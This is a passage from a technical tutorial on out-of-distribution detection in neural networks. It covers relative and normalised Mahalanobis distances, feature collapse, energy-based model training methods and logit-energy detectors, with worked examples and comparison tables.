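Suppose there are two classes and 512 features, each with variance 1 within a class. In the first feature, the class means are −5 and 5, and OOD inputs are centred at 0. The other 511 features have the same distribution for both classes and for OOD inputs. The first feature raises the squared distance of OOD inputs by about 17 on average, but the other features add variation with a standard deviation of 32, so the plain distance has an AUROC of only 0.65. The class and background Gaussians are identical in those 511 features, so subtracting the background distance cancels their contribution and raises the AUROC to 0.999.

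Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. OOD inputs were farther from the class means along the 120 directions with the largest variance. They looked like ID inputs along the remaining directions, which contributed much of the total distance. The useful directions vary between networks, though. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) describes a vision transformer for which the directions with the smallest variance gave the best detection.

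Subtracting the background also has a cost. The matrix Σ₀ equals Σ plus the scatter of the class means around μ₀, and C class means span at most C − 1 directions. After we rescale the features so that Σ is the identity matrix, the two distances cancel exactly in every direction outside that span. With ten classes, the relative distance thus uses at most nine directions, and it misses an OOD input that is unusual only in the others, however far away it is. Those nine directions are also the ones that LDA uses to classify. This may be why relative Mahalanobis and the softmax probability often perform similarly:

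| Network | ID / OOD | Plain distance | Relative distance | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.714 | 0.818 | – |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
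| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.995 |

The relative distance improved detection most when the network had not been trained on the ID classes, and slightly worsened it for the fine-tuned transformer. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the features that don't distinguish the classes, which leaves less for the background term to correct.

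The relative distance was also more stable during training. For a classifier of DNA sequences, the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.662 after 50,000 training steps to 0.531 after 500,000, even though the classifier's test accuracy rose. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with the accuracy and ended at 0.690.

### Preventing feature collapse

None of these distances can detect an OOD input whose features match those of an ID input. Mukhoti and colleagues' *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU, 2021) calls this feature collapse. DDU constrains the network during training to make different inputs less likely to have the same features, then fits a Gaussian to each class.

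Spectral normalisation is one part of the constraint. It divides a layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and so limits how far apart the layer can move two similar inputs. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) uses spectral normalisation so that meaningless changes to the input don't change the features much, which makes a simple Gaussian fit more reliable.

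This alone doesn't prevent collapse, since a layer that maps every input to zero never stretches distances. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) therefore combines it with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer computes x + g(x), and g multiplies distances by at most k < 1, the distance between two outputs is between (1 − k) and (1 + k) times the distance between the inputs, so different inputs can't have the same output.

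The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With k = 0.5 and 20 layers, the final distance could be a millionth of the original. The guarantee also requires the output to have at least as many dimensions as the input. Any continuous map from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features must give some different images identical features. Pixel distance also doesn't measure difference in meaning, so a wolf and a husky in similar photographs may still have similar features.

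DDU checks for collapse by comparing the densities of ID and OOD features. In its example, the two density ranges overlap without the constraint and separate with it. Separate ranges rule out collapse for the inputs tested, because identical features would have identical densities. Different features can also have the same density, so an overlap doesn't prove collapse.

### Several Gaussians per class

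A class can contain distinct groups, such as yachts and ferries in a class of boats. A single Gaussian may then be densest in the gap between the groups, as in the earlier example with two clusters. We can instead fit a small mixture within each class. The labels no longer identify which component produced each image, so we again need EM and have to choose its starting values and the number of components.

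Using several components per class also leaves fewer images for each component. With five components per class on ImageNet, each would have about 260 images for 2,048 features, so a tied covariance would be even more necessary. The cluster experiments by Sehwag and colleagues suggest that extra components may help little in the last layer, but this is only indirect evidence about splitting a class because they clustered the whole dataset without using labels. Müller and Hein (2025) write in *Mahalanobis++* that nobody has yet successfully adapted more general Gaussian mixtures to ImageNet without changing how the network is trained.

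### When the tied Gaussian doesn't fit

The Mahalanobis distance performs much better with some networks than with others, even among accurate ones. Müller and Hein compare two vision transformers on NINCO, a set of OOD images checked to exclude ImageNet's classes. The distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B, which classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. It had an FPR95 of 31.3% with a ViT-B/16 trained using the augreg recipe, even though that network's accuracy was lower, at 84.5%.

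Müller and Hein trace the difference to the norms (lengths) of the feature vectors. Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian should all have nearly the same norm, as with the Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. When they sampled from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features, the norms within each class did vary little. The norms of the real features varied much more, both within and between classes. The real features also had heavier tails than a Gaussian in the individual directions they examined.

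The classes did not share a covariance either. In a typical direction, the variance of one class differed from the pooled variance by about 51% for SwinV2-B, compared with 22% for the ViT. (These are root-mean-square averages, calculated from the paper's squared deviations of 0.26 and 0.05.)

A tied covariance can hurt detection when the classes have different variances. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 1 and 9 in some direction, so the tied variance is 5. An OOD input 3 units from the mean of the narrow class is three of that class's standard deviations away, but only 1.3 tied standard deviations away. An ID input 6 units from the mean of the wide class is two of that class's standard deviations away, but 2.7 tied standard deviations away. The detector therefore ranks the ID input as more suspicious than the OOD input.

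In SwinV2-B, inputs with small feature norms had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD images with small norms as ID. Detection improved when Müller and Hein increased the norms of OOD features and got worse when they reduced them. This helps to explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept black or other single-colour images, which tend to produce weak activations and therefore small feature vectors.

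*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes how outlying features can stretch the covariance towards OOD inputs, which reduces those inputs' Mahalanobis distance. It adjusts the covariance matrix to correct this.

### Normalising the features

Mahalanobis++ replaces each feature vector z with z/‖z‖, which keeps only its direction, before estimating the means and covariance. It normalizes the feature vectors of test inputs in the same way. For SwinV2-B, normalization brought the feature distribution closer to a Gaussian and reduced the typical difference between class and pooled variances from 51% to 35%.

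Normalisation also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At the 95% threshold, the plain detector rejected test images from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the normalised one from 728. The same number of images chosen at random would come from roughly 900 classes, so part of the misfit remains.

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models on five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 over the datasets for some of the models and for all 44:

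| Model | Plain distance | Normalised | Relative | Relative, normalised | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% | 40.0% |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 39.8% | 32.5% | 37.9% | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0% | 21.0% | 25.9% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% | 54.3% |
| Average of 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% | 48.9% |

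Normalisation improved the plain distance for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions are ViTs trained with augreg, whose norms were already close to what the Gaussian model predicts. One ResNet-50 inflates the average gain because it dropped from 95.5% to 44.5%, but the average gain is still 6.6 points without it. For eight models trained on CIFAR-100, the average fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

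The gain was larger on NINCO, averaging 10.9 points. SwinV2-B's FPR95 there fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the augreg ViT's with the plain distance. Normalisation also helped on 17 kinds of synthetic images, made up of noise and other simple patterns. With the plain distance, a SwinV2 model had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 10 of the 17, and a CLIP model did on 14. With normalisation, both models had an FPR95 below 10% on all 17.

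Janiak and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Across 12 vision transformers, normalisation reduced the average FPR95 from 37.2% to 36.0%, but it raised FPR95 by about three points for two ViTs. Much of the difference is probably because their models don't include the Swin and ConvNeXt families, where Müller and Hein found some of the largest gains.

A generalisation of Mahalanobis++ replaces the features z with z/‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves them unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between models and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in norm. β is chosen using two measurements of the ID features: how many directions the data vary in locally, and how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. This reduced the average to 35.3%. The norm can therefore be informative in some networks, even though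 it is misleading in others.

### Does the Gaussian shape matter?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. It normalises the features and scores a test input by its distance to the k-th nearest training input. A small distance means that the local density of training inputs is high. The method can follow clusters of any shape, but it has to search the training features for every test input. For ImageNet with 2,048 features per image, the training features take up about 10 gigabytes, while the class means and tied covariance need about 25 megabytes.

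The Gaussian shape does not appear to be the main weakness of the Mahalanobis distance, because nearest neighbours, which do not assume that shape, did worse on average than the normalised Mahalanobis distance in two studies. In Müller and Hein's tests, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, compared with 34.9% for the normalised distance. Janiak and colleagues report averages of 40.1% and 36.0%, respectively. Nearest neighbours beat the plain Mahalanobis distance on some networks with badly behaved norms, including SwinV2-B, but the normalised distance did better than nearest neighbours on those networks.

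These comparisons change the scaling of the features as well as the shape. The nearest-neighbour method uses Euclidean distance, in which the directions with the largest variance count most, while the Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, Sehwag and colleagues found that the directions with the largest variance were the least useful for detection. Rescaling may therefore account for much of the Gaussian's advantage, and a fairer test would rescale the features before searching for neighbours.

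Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with small normalising flows for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.761 without a background model but fell from 0.810 to 0.783 with one. On these features, switching to the more flexible density changed the AUROC less than subtracting the background from the Gaussian density did.

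## How an energy-based model is trained

The small normalising flows that Ren and colleagues tried in place of Gaussians can follow more complicated shapes, but every layer of a flow has to be invertible. An energy-based model (EBM) drops this restriction. It takes any function E(x), usually a neural network that outputs a single number, and defines the density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

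E(x) is the energy, and the integral Z, called the partition function, makes the density integrate to one. A Gaussian is a special case whose energy is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. We have a formula for Z in that case, but not when the energy is a neural network. Approximating Z on even a coarse grid with ten values per dimension would take 10^3,072 network evaluations for a CIFAR-sized image.

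Song and Kingma (2021) point out in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* that almost any regression network can serve as the energy, provided Z is finite. Training the network is the difficult part.

### When the partition function matters

The log-density is −E(x) − log Z, and log Z is the same for every input, so −E(x) ranks inputs in the same order as the density does. A detector can therefore apply its threshold to the energy, as Elflein (2021) does in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*. It can also apply a threshold to the likelihood ratio between two fixed EBMs without computing either partition function, because the logarithms of the two partition functions differ by a constant.

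We need Z to compare how well two models fit the same input. For example, the energy E(x) = θx²/2 gives the density N(0, 1/θ). At x = 1, lowering θ from 1 to 0.25 lowers the energy from 0.5 to 0.125, but it also lowers the density from 0.24 to 0.18, because the wider model has a larger Z. For the same reason, we can't tell from energies alone which of two training checkpoints fits better or, if we trained a separate EBM for each class, which class gives an input the highest density.

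Training chooses between values of θ, so it has to compare models in this way. If the data have mean 0 and variance 4, their average energy is 2θ. Minimising this alone would drive θ to zero and then below it. A neural network could reduce the average even more easily by subtracting a constant from its output, which lowers every energy without changing the density.

### The likelihood gradient

Maximum likelihood avoids this by including log Z, and we can find the gradient of log Z without calculating Z itself. Differentiating the integral gives

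∇_θ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ exp(−E(x)) (−∇_θ E(x)) dx = −E_model[∇_θ E(x)],

where E_model[·] is an average over samples from the model. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

−E_data[∇_θ E(x)] + E_model[∇_θ E(x)].

Following this gradient lowers the energy of the training data and raises the energy of the model's own samples. The net effect is to raise the energy where the model produces too many samples and lower it where it produces too few. The raising and lowering cancel when the model matches the data.

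For E(x) = θx²/2, the derivative of the energy with respect to θ is x²/2. Its average over data with variance 4 is 2. Its average over the model is 1/(2θ), or 0.5 at θ = 1. The gradient is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so training reduces θ and widens the model. Training stops when 1/(2θ) = 2, which gives θ = 0.25 and a variance of 4, the same as the data's.

### Sampling with Langevin steps

The gradient requires samples from the model, and these have to be redrawn as the energy changes. Langevin sampling starts from some point x₀ and repeats the update

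x_{k+1} = x_k − (ε²/2) ∇_x E(x_k) + ε z_k,

where z_k is standard Gaussian noise and ε sets the step size. The gradient here is with respect to the input, so Z drops out again. Under some regularity conditions, the final point follows the model's distribution as ε goes to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity.

Without the noise, each chain would descend to a nearby minimum of the energy. Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026) show this in *Energy Generative Modeling* on a distribution with eight Gaussian clusters. The noise-free samples resembled the target most closely after about 50 steps, but by 200 steps they had collapsed onto eight points. With noise, the samples reached the target distribution after about 100 steps and stayed there.

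Running chains to convergence at every training step would take too long for images. The usual compromise follows Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*:

1. Draw a batch of training inputs.
2. Start each chain from a stored sample from an earlier training step (95% of the time) or from uniform noise (5%). The collection of stored samples is called a replay buffer.
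3. Run a fixed number of Langevin steps.
4. Update the network to lower the energy of the training inputs and raise that of the final samples, with a small penalty on the squares of both energies.
5. Add the final samples to the buffer.

The likelihood gradient depends only on differences in energy, so without the penalty the energies themselves can drift to numerically unstable values. Du and Mordatch also apply spectral normalisation to every layer, because sharp changes in the energy's gradient make the sampler unstable.

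Training is sensitive to its settings. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, found that training consistently diverged with 20-step chains, a length used in earlier work, but was stable with 100 steps. They also added Gaussian noise to the training inputs to stabilise it further.

*Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) uses a similar recipe for ImageNet. The energy is a transformer that takes a compressed code of 4,096 numbers for each image. Chains run for 40 steps, and 99% of them start from a buffer of 16,000 samples. A sample has therefore been through about 100 runs on average, or 4,000 Langevin steps. Each training step replaces 256 stored samples at random, so a sample waits about 62 training steps between runs. Its history spans roughly 6,000 training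 steps, during which the energy keeps changing. This architecture did not need spectral normalisation.

They multiply the energy's gradient by 500 and use noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. For that much noise, the Langevin formula would multiply the gradient by only 0.05²/2 = 0.00125, which is 400,000 times smaller. If the steps were small enough for the formula to hold, their sampler would therefore draw from a density proportional to exp(−400,000 E(x)), not exp(−E(x)). This scaling wouldn't by itself harm a detector, because multiplying the energy by a positive constant leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. But it means we can't read differences in this energy as differences in log-density.

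Sampling takes up most of the computation. Lee and colleagues estimate that the 40 Langevin steps require about as much computation as 80 forward passes through the network, whereas a whole training step of a diffusion model requires about three. Their largest model still used less computation in total than the diffusion models they compared it with, because it needed far fewer training steps.

### What short chains do to the energy

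If the Markov chains are too short, their samples follow a different distribution from the model's. Training then stops when the samples' distribution matches the data, even though the energy can be quite wrong.

We can calculate the effect in the example above. With ε² = 0.1, each Langevin step multiplies x by 1 − 0.05θ and adds noise with variance 0.1, so we know the variance of the samples after any number of steps. Training stops when that variance is 4. The table gives the result for chains that start afresh each time:

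| Chains start from | Steps | θ at which training stops | Variance of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with very small ε | Until convergence | 0.25 | 4 |
| N(0, 1) | 40 | 0.098 | 10.2 |
| N(0, 1) | 20 | −0.21 | None, since Z is infinite |
| N(0, 9) | 40 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| The training data | Any number | 0.252 | 4.0 |

The 20-step chains starting from N(0, 1) can't spread to a variance of 4 unless the energy pushes them away from zero. Training therefore produces an energy that falls with distance from the data. A detector using this energy would rank the most distant inputs as the most in-distribution. The sampler's output still has exactly the right variance, so good samples don't prove that the energy is a good density estimate.

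The last row of the table shows contrastive divergence (Hinton, 2002), which starts each chain at a training input. If the model already matches the data, a Langevin step barely changes the distribution of the samples, so even one step is enough in this example. The small remaining error comes from the finite step size. However, the chains stay close to the data, so they can't reach low-energy regions far from it. Persistent contrastive divergence continues the chains from one training step to the next, and the replay buffer extends that idea.

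Image models show signs of the same problem. If the chains had converged, running them longer would not change the distribution of samples. But when Lee and colleagues ran their trained model for 80 steps instead of 40, precision (the share of generated images that look like real ones) rose from 0.65 to 0.81, while recall (the share of real images that resemble generated ones) fell from 0.65 to 0.51. Training had matched the distribution at 40 steps to the data, but that distribution was evidently not the one defined by the model's energy function. Du and Mordatch likewise found that long chains produced oversaturated images.

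Lee and colleagues try to reduce the bias with an extra loss that brings the sampler closer to the model. The loss trains the network so that its chains end at low energies and far from the nearest stored sample. The distance term is meant to stop the chains from all ending in the same place. They backpropagate the loss through only the last Langevin step, because using all 40 would take too much memory. The loss may improve the samples, but it doesn't guarantee that the chains converge.

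### Clusters that the chains cannot cross between

To move between two separate clusters, a chain has to pass through the high-energy region between them. For equal clusters N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), the energy at the midpoint is 3.8 nats higher than at the cluster centres. Moving the means to −6 and 6 raises this barrier to 17.3 nats. The average crossing time grows roughly exponentially with the barrier's height, so it becomes several hundred thousand times longer. Wang and colleagues note that the standard guarantee on Langevin convergence also weakens exponentially with this height.

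If a chain never crosses between clusters, the network can still learn the shape of the chain's cluster, but not how much probability that cluster should have. Suppose 90% of the data are in the left-hand cluster and 10% in the right-hand one. Let b be a constant that the network adds to the energy throughout the right-hand cluster. The likelihood gradient for b is that cluster's share of the samples minus its share of the data. With proper sampling, raising b moves samples out of the cluster until the two shares match.

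If the chains can't cross between clusters, the share of samples in each cluster depends only on where the chains start. When they start from the training data, 10% of them are always in the right-hand cluster, so the gradient is zero for every value of b and training can't correct a wrong value. When they start from noise and half end up in each cluster, the gradient stays at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Training then keeps raising b until the energy penalty stops it or the right-hand cluster's energy is so high that chains begin to escape.

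Du and Mordatch present uniform starting points as an advantage because they make the sampler equally likely to explore every mode. This helps the sampler find all the clusters, but to weight them correctly, it must visit each cluster in proportion to its probability.

Wrong weights matter because a detector applies one threshold to all clusters. Suppose each cluster holds half the data, but the energy of the right-hand one is 10 nats too high. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs then accepts everything within 4.8 standard deviations of the left-hand mean, but only within 1.6 of the right-hand mean. The detector rejects 10% of the right-hand cluster and almost none of the left-hand one, and it accepts OOD inputs far from the left-hand mean. If the right-hand cluster held only 4% of the data, a large enough error would make the detector reject all of it and still accept 95% of ID inputs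 overall. A Gaussian mixture avoids this error because EM sets each weight to the component's share of the training data.

### Score matching

Score matching avoids sampling altogether. It compares gradients of the log-density with respect to x, which statisticians call scores (these have nothing to do with detection scores). If two densities have the same gradient everywhere, they are equal, because both integrate to one. Training therefore minimises

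½ E_data‖∇_x log p_data(x) + ∇_x E(x)‖².

We don't know the gradient of the data's log-density, but integration by parts turns the objective into

E_data[½‖∇_x E(x)‖² − Σᵢ ∂²E(x)/∂xᵢ²] + constant.

In the Gaussian example this is 2θ² − θ plus a constant, and its minimum is again at θ = 0.25. (Song and Kingma print the second-derivative term with a plus sign, which would give −0.25.)

Calculating all the second derivatives takes too much computation for images. Sliced score matching replaces their sum with vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of E and v is a random vector, for instance with entries of 1 and −1. The average of vᵀHv over v equals the sum, and each input needs only one direction instead of 3,072.

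Denoising score matching needs no second derivatives. It adds noise with standard deviation σ to each input and trains the energy's gradient to point along the added noise, so that stepping against the gradient removes the noise. The model therefore learns the density of the noisy data. With σ = 1, training in the Gaussian example converges to θ = 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. A smaller σ reduces this error, but the training objective becomes noisier as σ approaches zero.

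Score matching has trouble learning the weights of widely separated clusters, as do methods that rely on sampling chains when the chains can't cross between clusters. The weights noticeably affect the gradient of the log-density only in the gap between clusters, where there are almost no data. Suppose the data are split equally between clusters at −6 and 6, but the model gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.51 nats, which is a serious error, but the score matching objective is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ above its minimum, too little to detect with any realistic amount of data. Adding noise wide enough to fill the gap would make the error detectable, but would also blur the density that the detector needs.

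### Noise-contrastive estimation

Another way to avoid Langevin sampling is to turn density estimation into classification. In noise-contrastive estimation, we choose a noise distribution p_n whose density we can calculate, draw as many noise samples as data, and write the model as log p(x) = −E(x) − c. We then train the probability

p(x)/[p(x) + p_n(x)]

to tell data from noise. The constant c is just another parameter. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best classifier has p equal to the data density, so c becomes log Z. If the noise covers both of two clusters, this objective can also learn their weights, because it compares the data with a known density in each cluster.

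The method works well only if the noise resembles the data. Suppose each coordinate has variance 4 in the data and 5 in the noise. A single coordinate barely distinguishes the two, but with 3,072 independent coordinates the correct log-ratio averages about 36 nats on the data, and the classifier almost never makes a mistake. Even a rough energy can then separate data from noise, so minimizing the loss further does little to make the learned density more accurate.

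For this reason, Elflein and colleagues leave noise-contrastive estimation out of their comparison. Flow contrastive estimation instead trains a normalising flow to produce increasingly realistic noise, but they found it prohibitively slow.

### Learning the sampler

Variational Entropy Regularized Approximate maximum likelihood (VERA), introduced by Grathwohl and colleagues, replaces Langevin chains with a second network that generates samples in one pass. It uses the fact that, for any distribution q,

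log Z ≥ E_q[−E(x)] + H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of q. The two sides are equal if q matches the model. VERA trains the generator to raise the right-hand side, which rewards samples that have low energy but are still varied. The energy network then uses the result in place of log Z.

The generator's entropy is hard to calculate, so VERA approximates it. The entropy may also get much less weight than the formula calls for. Elflein and colleagues found training most stable with a weight of 0.0001. At that weight, the generator's ideal distribution is proportional to exp(−10,000 E(x)), which is far more concentrated than the model's.

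Training also runs into difficulty if the generator doesn't keep up. The negative log-likelihood is the average energy of the data plus log Z, so replacing log Z with a lower bound makes the objective a lower bound on the negative log-likelihood. In the Gaussian example, if the generator is stuck at variance 1, the energy network's objective is 2θ − 0.5θ plus a constant, which training can reduce without limit by making θ more negative. If the generator is stuck at variance 9, the objective is 2θ − 4.5θ plus a constant, and θ grows without limit.

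In *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the energy of the training inputs drifted towards minus infinity in a test on toy data. When they gave a generator the true log-density as its target, it still missed some of the modes.

Geng and colleagues address this by using two bounds. The generator still raises the lower bound, but the energy network now minimises an upper bound. One version of the upper bound adds a penalty on the size of ∇_x E(x) + ∇_x log q(x), which is zero if the generator matches the model. With the generator stuck at variance 1, a squared penalty adds a positive multiple of (θ − 1)² to the objective. This eventually outweighs the linear term, so θ settles at a finite value. In their toy example, the energies no longer diverged. However, the result still depends on the generator, and the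 penalty they compute only approximates the bound.

### Diffusion and energy matching

Diffusion recovery likelihood keeps Langevin sampling but makes each sampling problem easier. It adds noise to a training input x to get x̃, and trains the model to recover x from it. The conditional density is proportional to

exp(−E(x) − ‖x̃ − x‖²/(2σ²)).

The extra term keeps the chain near x̃, so it has less space to explore. In the Gaussian example with θ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the combined energy has 17 times the curvature of E alone, so the chain converges about 17 times as fast. The full method uses a series of noise levels, and the energy depends on the level.

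At a low noise level, however, the noisy sample x̃ is enough to identify the cluster x came from. Any constant added to that whole cluster's energy then cancels in the conditional density of x given x̃, so training again determines the cluster weights poorly. Higher noise levels contain information about the weights, but to use it, a detector would have to combine noise levels or use the density of noisy data.

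Some newer methods return to one energy for all noise levels. Energy Matching, introduced by Balcerak and colleagues in 2025, combines a transport objective, which makes the energy's gradient carry noise towards the data, with a contrastive objective similar to the likelihood gradient, which shapes the energy near the data. Lee and colleagues note that its experiments used images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. Far from the data, the energy reflects the route from noise to data and need not equal a log-density, so it is unclear how well a detector could use it to score distant inputs.

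Equilibrium Matching learns a single gradient field by regression and leaves the energy implicit, but a detector needs the energy itself. According to Lee and colleagues, versions of Equilibrium Matching that output an explicit energy generate much worse images. Their own model outputs the energy as a single number and uses only samples from its own sampling chains as negative examples, which shows that the older contrastive approach can work on large images.

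### Where neither data nor samples go

A Gaussian mixture's density always falls toward zero far from the data, but the energy a neural network assigns there depends on how the network extrapolates, which varies with its architecture and initial weights.

The likelihood gradient can correct this only at points in the data or the samples. Suppose an energy fits N(0, 4) perfectly near the data but drops to −10 in an interval of length 1 around x = 50. That interval would hold 99.98% of the model's probability. An exact sampler would draw almost every sample from it, and training would quickly raise the energy there. Short chains that start near zero would never reach it, so training would converge without correcting the error, and a detector would rank 50 as more in-distribution than any training input.

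Even exact sampling doesn't remove regions that have extremely high density but hold almost no probability, like the thin region in the earlier discussion of flows.

The regularisers only partly help. The penalty on squared energies applies to the same data and samples as the rest of the loss. Spectral normalisation limits how quickly the energy can change with distance, but it doesn't make the energy rise. Lee and colleagues keep their chains inside a ball that contains more than 99.99% of the training codes. This stabilises sampling but leaves the energy outside the ball without direct training.

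Starting chains from uniform noise also trains the model on images that look like static, and on intermediate images if the chains end before they reach the data. This may be why Elflein and colleagues found that models trained this way detected pure noise perfectly but were erratic on images of a single constant value.

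## Reading a classifier's logits as an energy

Training an EBM from scratch is slow and unstable, and most people who need a detector already have a classifier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, read an energy straight from the classifier's outputs. If f_c(x) is the logit of class c, the logit energy is

E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T),

and the detector rejects inputs whose energy is high. The temperature T controls how much the smaller logits count. As T approaches zero, the energy approaches minus the largest logit. As T grows, it approaches minus the average logit, apart from a constant. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000, found that high ones made ID and OOD inputs harder to separate, and recommend T = 1, which leaves nothing to tune.

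At T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. The maximum softmax probability therefore depends only on how far the largest logit exceeds the others, whereas the energy also depends on how large the logits are. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number have maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

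The original results, now mainly of historical interest, come from a Wide ResNet tested on six OOD datasets. With CIFAR-10 as ID, replacing the softmax probability with the energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% and raised the average AUROC from 0.909 to 0.919. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6% and the average AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.796. The improvement was uneven. For CIFAR-10 against Textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8%, but the AUROC worsened from 0.885 to 0.852. All six datasets were far-OOD, and one was the flawed resized version of LSUN.

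### What classifier training leaves open

Liu and colleagues justify the detector by writing log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z, so that low energy means high density. If Z is finite, this equation holds for the density that the energy defines. That density need not match the density of the training data, because nothing in classifier training makes the two agree.

Adding any function g(x) to all of a classifier's logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels in the softmax. The cross-entropy loss therefore stays the same, but at T = 1 the energy changes from E(x) to E(x) − g(x). If we choose g(x) = E(x), the new logits are the logarithms of the class probabilities. The classifier makes the same predictions, but its energy is zero for every input, so using the energy to detect out-of-distribution inputs gives an AUROC of 0.5. If we choose g(x) = E(x) + log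 q(x) instead, the energy defines whatever density q we like.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Density-driven Regularization for Out-of-distribution Detection*, also object that the classification loss doesn't enforce the density that Liu and colleagues assume. They add a penalty that compares each class's share of the training data with its share of the total of exp(f_c(x)) over a batch. This penalty can't ensure that density either, because one condition per class leaves g(x) almost entirely free. Their derivation also replaces an integral over the whole input space with an average over training inputs, which would be valid only if those inputs were uniformly distributed. A second penalty, which lowers the density of distorted ID images, constrains the energy more directly.

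It may then seem surprising that the logit energy detects anything. Part of the explanation is that, at T = 1, we can split it exactly into two terms:

−E(x) = f̄(x) − (1/C) Σ_c log p(c|x),

where f̄(x) is the average of the C logits. The second term depends only on the class probabilities. The first is the part that cross-entropy leaves open, since the loss's gradients with respect to the logits always sum to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore doesn't change the sum of the output layer's weight vectors, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks this sum towards zero. The average logit may then vary little from one input to another, which leaves the energy as mostly a measure of the classifier's certainty.

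This measure uses the probabilities of all the classes. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives two images a top probability of 99% each. It spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine classes for the first image, but for the second it gives nearly all of it to one class and a probability of one millionth to each of the other eight. The softmax detector gives both images the same score, but the second term above is 6.1 for the first image and 11.5 for the second. The energy thus favours images for which the classifier gives most classes a very low probability, as it might for a cat that looks a little like a dog but nothing like a truck.

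### The missing quadratic term

Even if we fix the logits in the most natural way, their energy need not follow the density. Suppose the features z of each class really do follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and tied covariance Σ, and the network outputs the discriminant logits of LDA,

f_c(z) = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c.

These logits leave out the quadratic term, which cancels in the class probabilities but not in the density:

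log p(z) = log Σ_c exp(f_c(z)) − ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ log det(2πΣ).

The logit energy contains only the log-sum-exp. Without the quadratic term, the estimated density has nothing to make it fall far from the data. For the equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) used earlier, the values are:

| z | Log-sum-exp of the logits | Remaining terms | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | −0.9 | −5.4 |
| 3 | 3.8 | −5.4 | −1.6 |
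| 10 | 24.8 | −50.9 | −26.1 |

The logit energy rejects the ambiguous point at 0, halfway between the classes, but ranks the remote point at 10 as more in-distribution than a class mean. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts every input more than 1.36 from zero, however far away. If OOD inputs are uniform between −10 and 10, the energy accepts 86% of them, whereas the true density accepts 39%. The partition function is infinite here, so the energy doesn't define a density unless we restrict inputs to a bounded region.

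In this example, the maximum softmax probability gives the same ranking as the logit energy because both rise steadily with distance from zero. The same is true of any two-class classifier whose average logit is constant.

The quadratic term also depends on directions in feature space that don't affect the logits. With ten classes, the logits depend on at most ten directions, so the energy can't detect an OOD input that is unusual only in the remaining directions. The relative Mahalanobis distance has the same limitation.

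The missing term does little harm if OOD images produce small features rather than extreme ones. For example, the Mahalanobis distance may accept single-colour images, but these tend to produce small logits, so the logit energy may reject them.

### Putting the Gaussian term back

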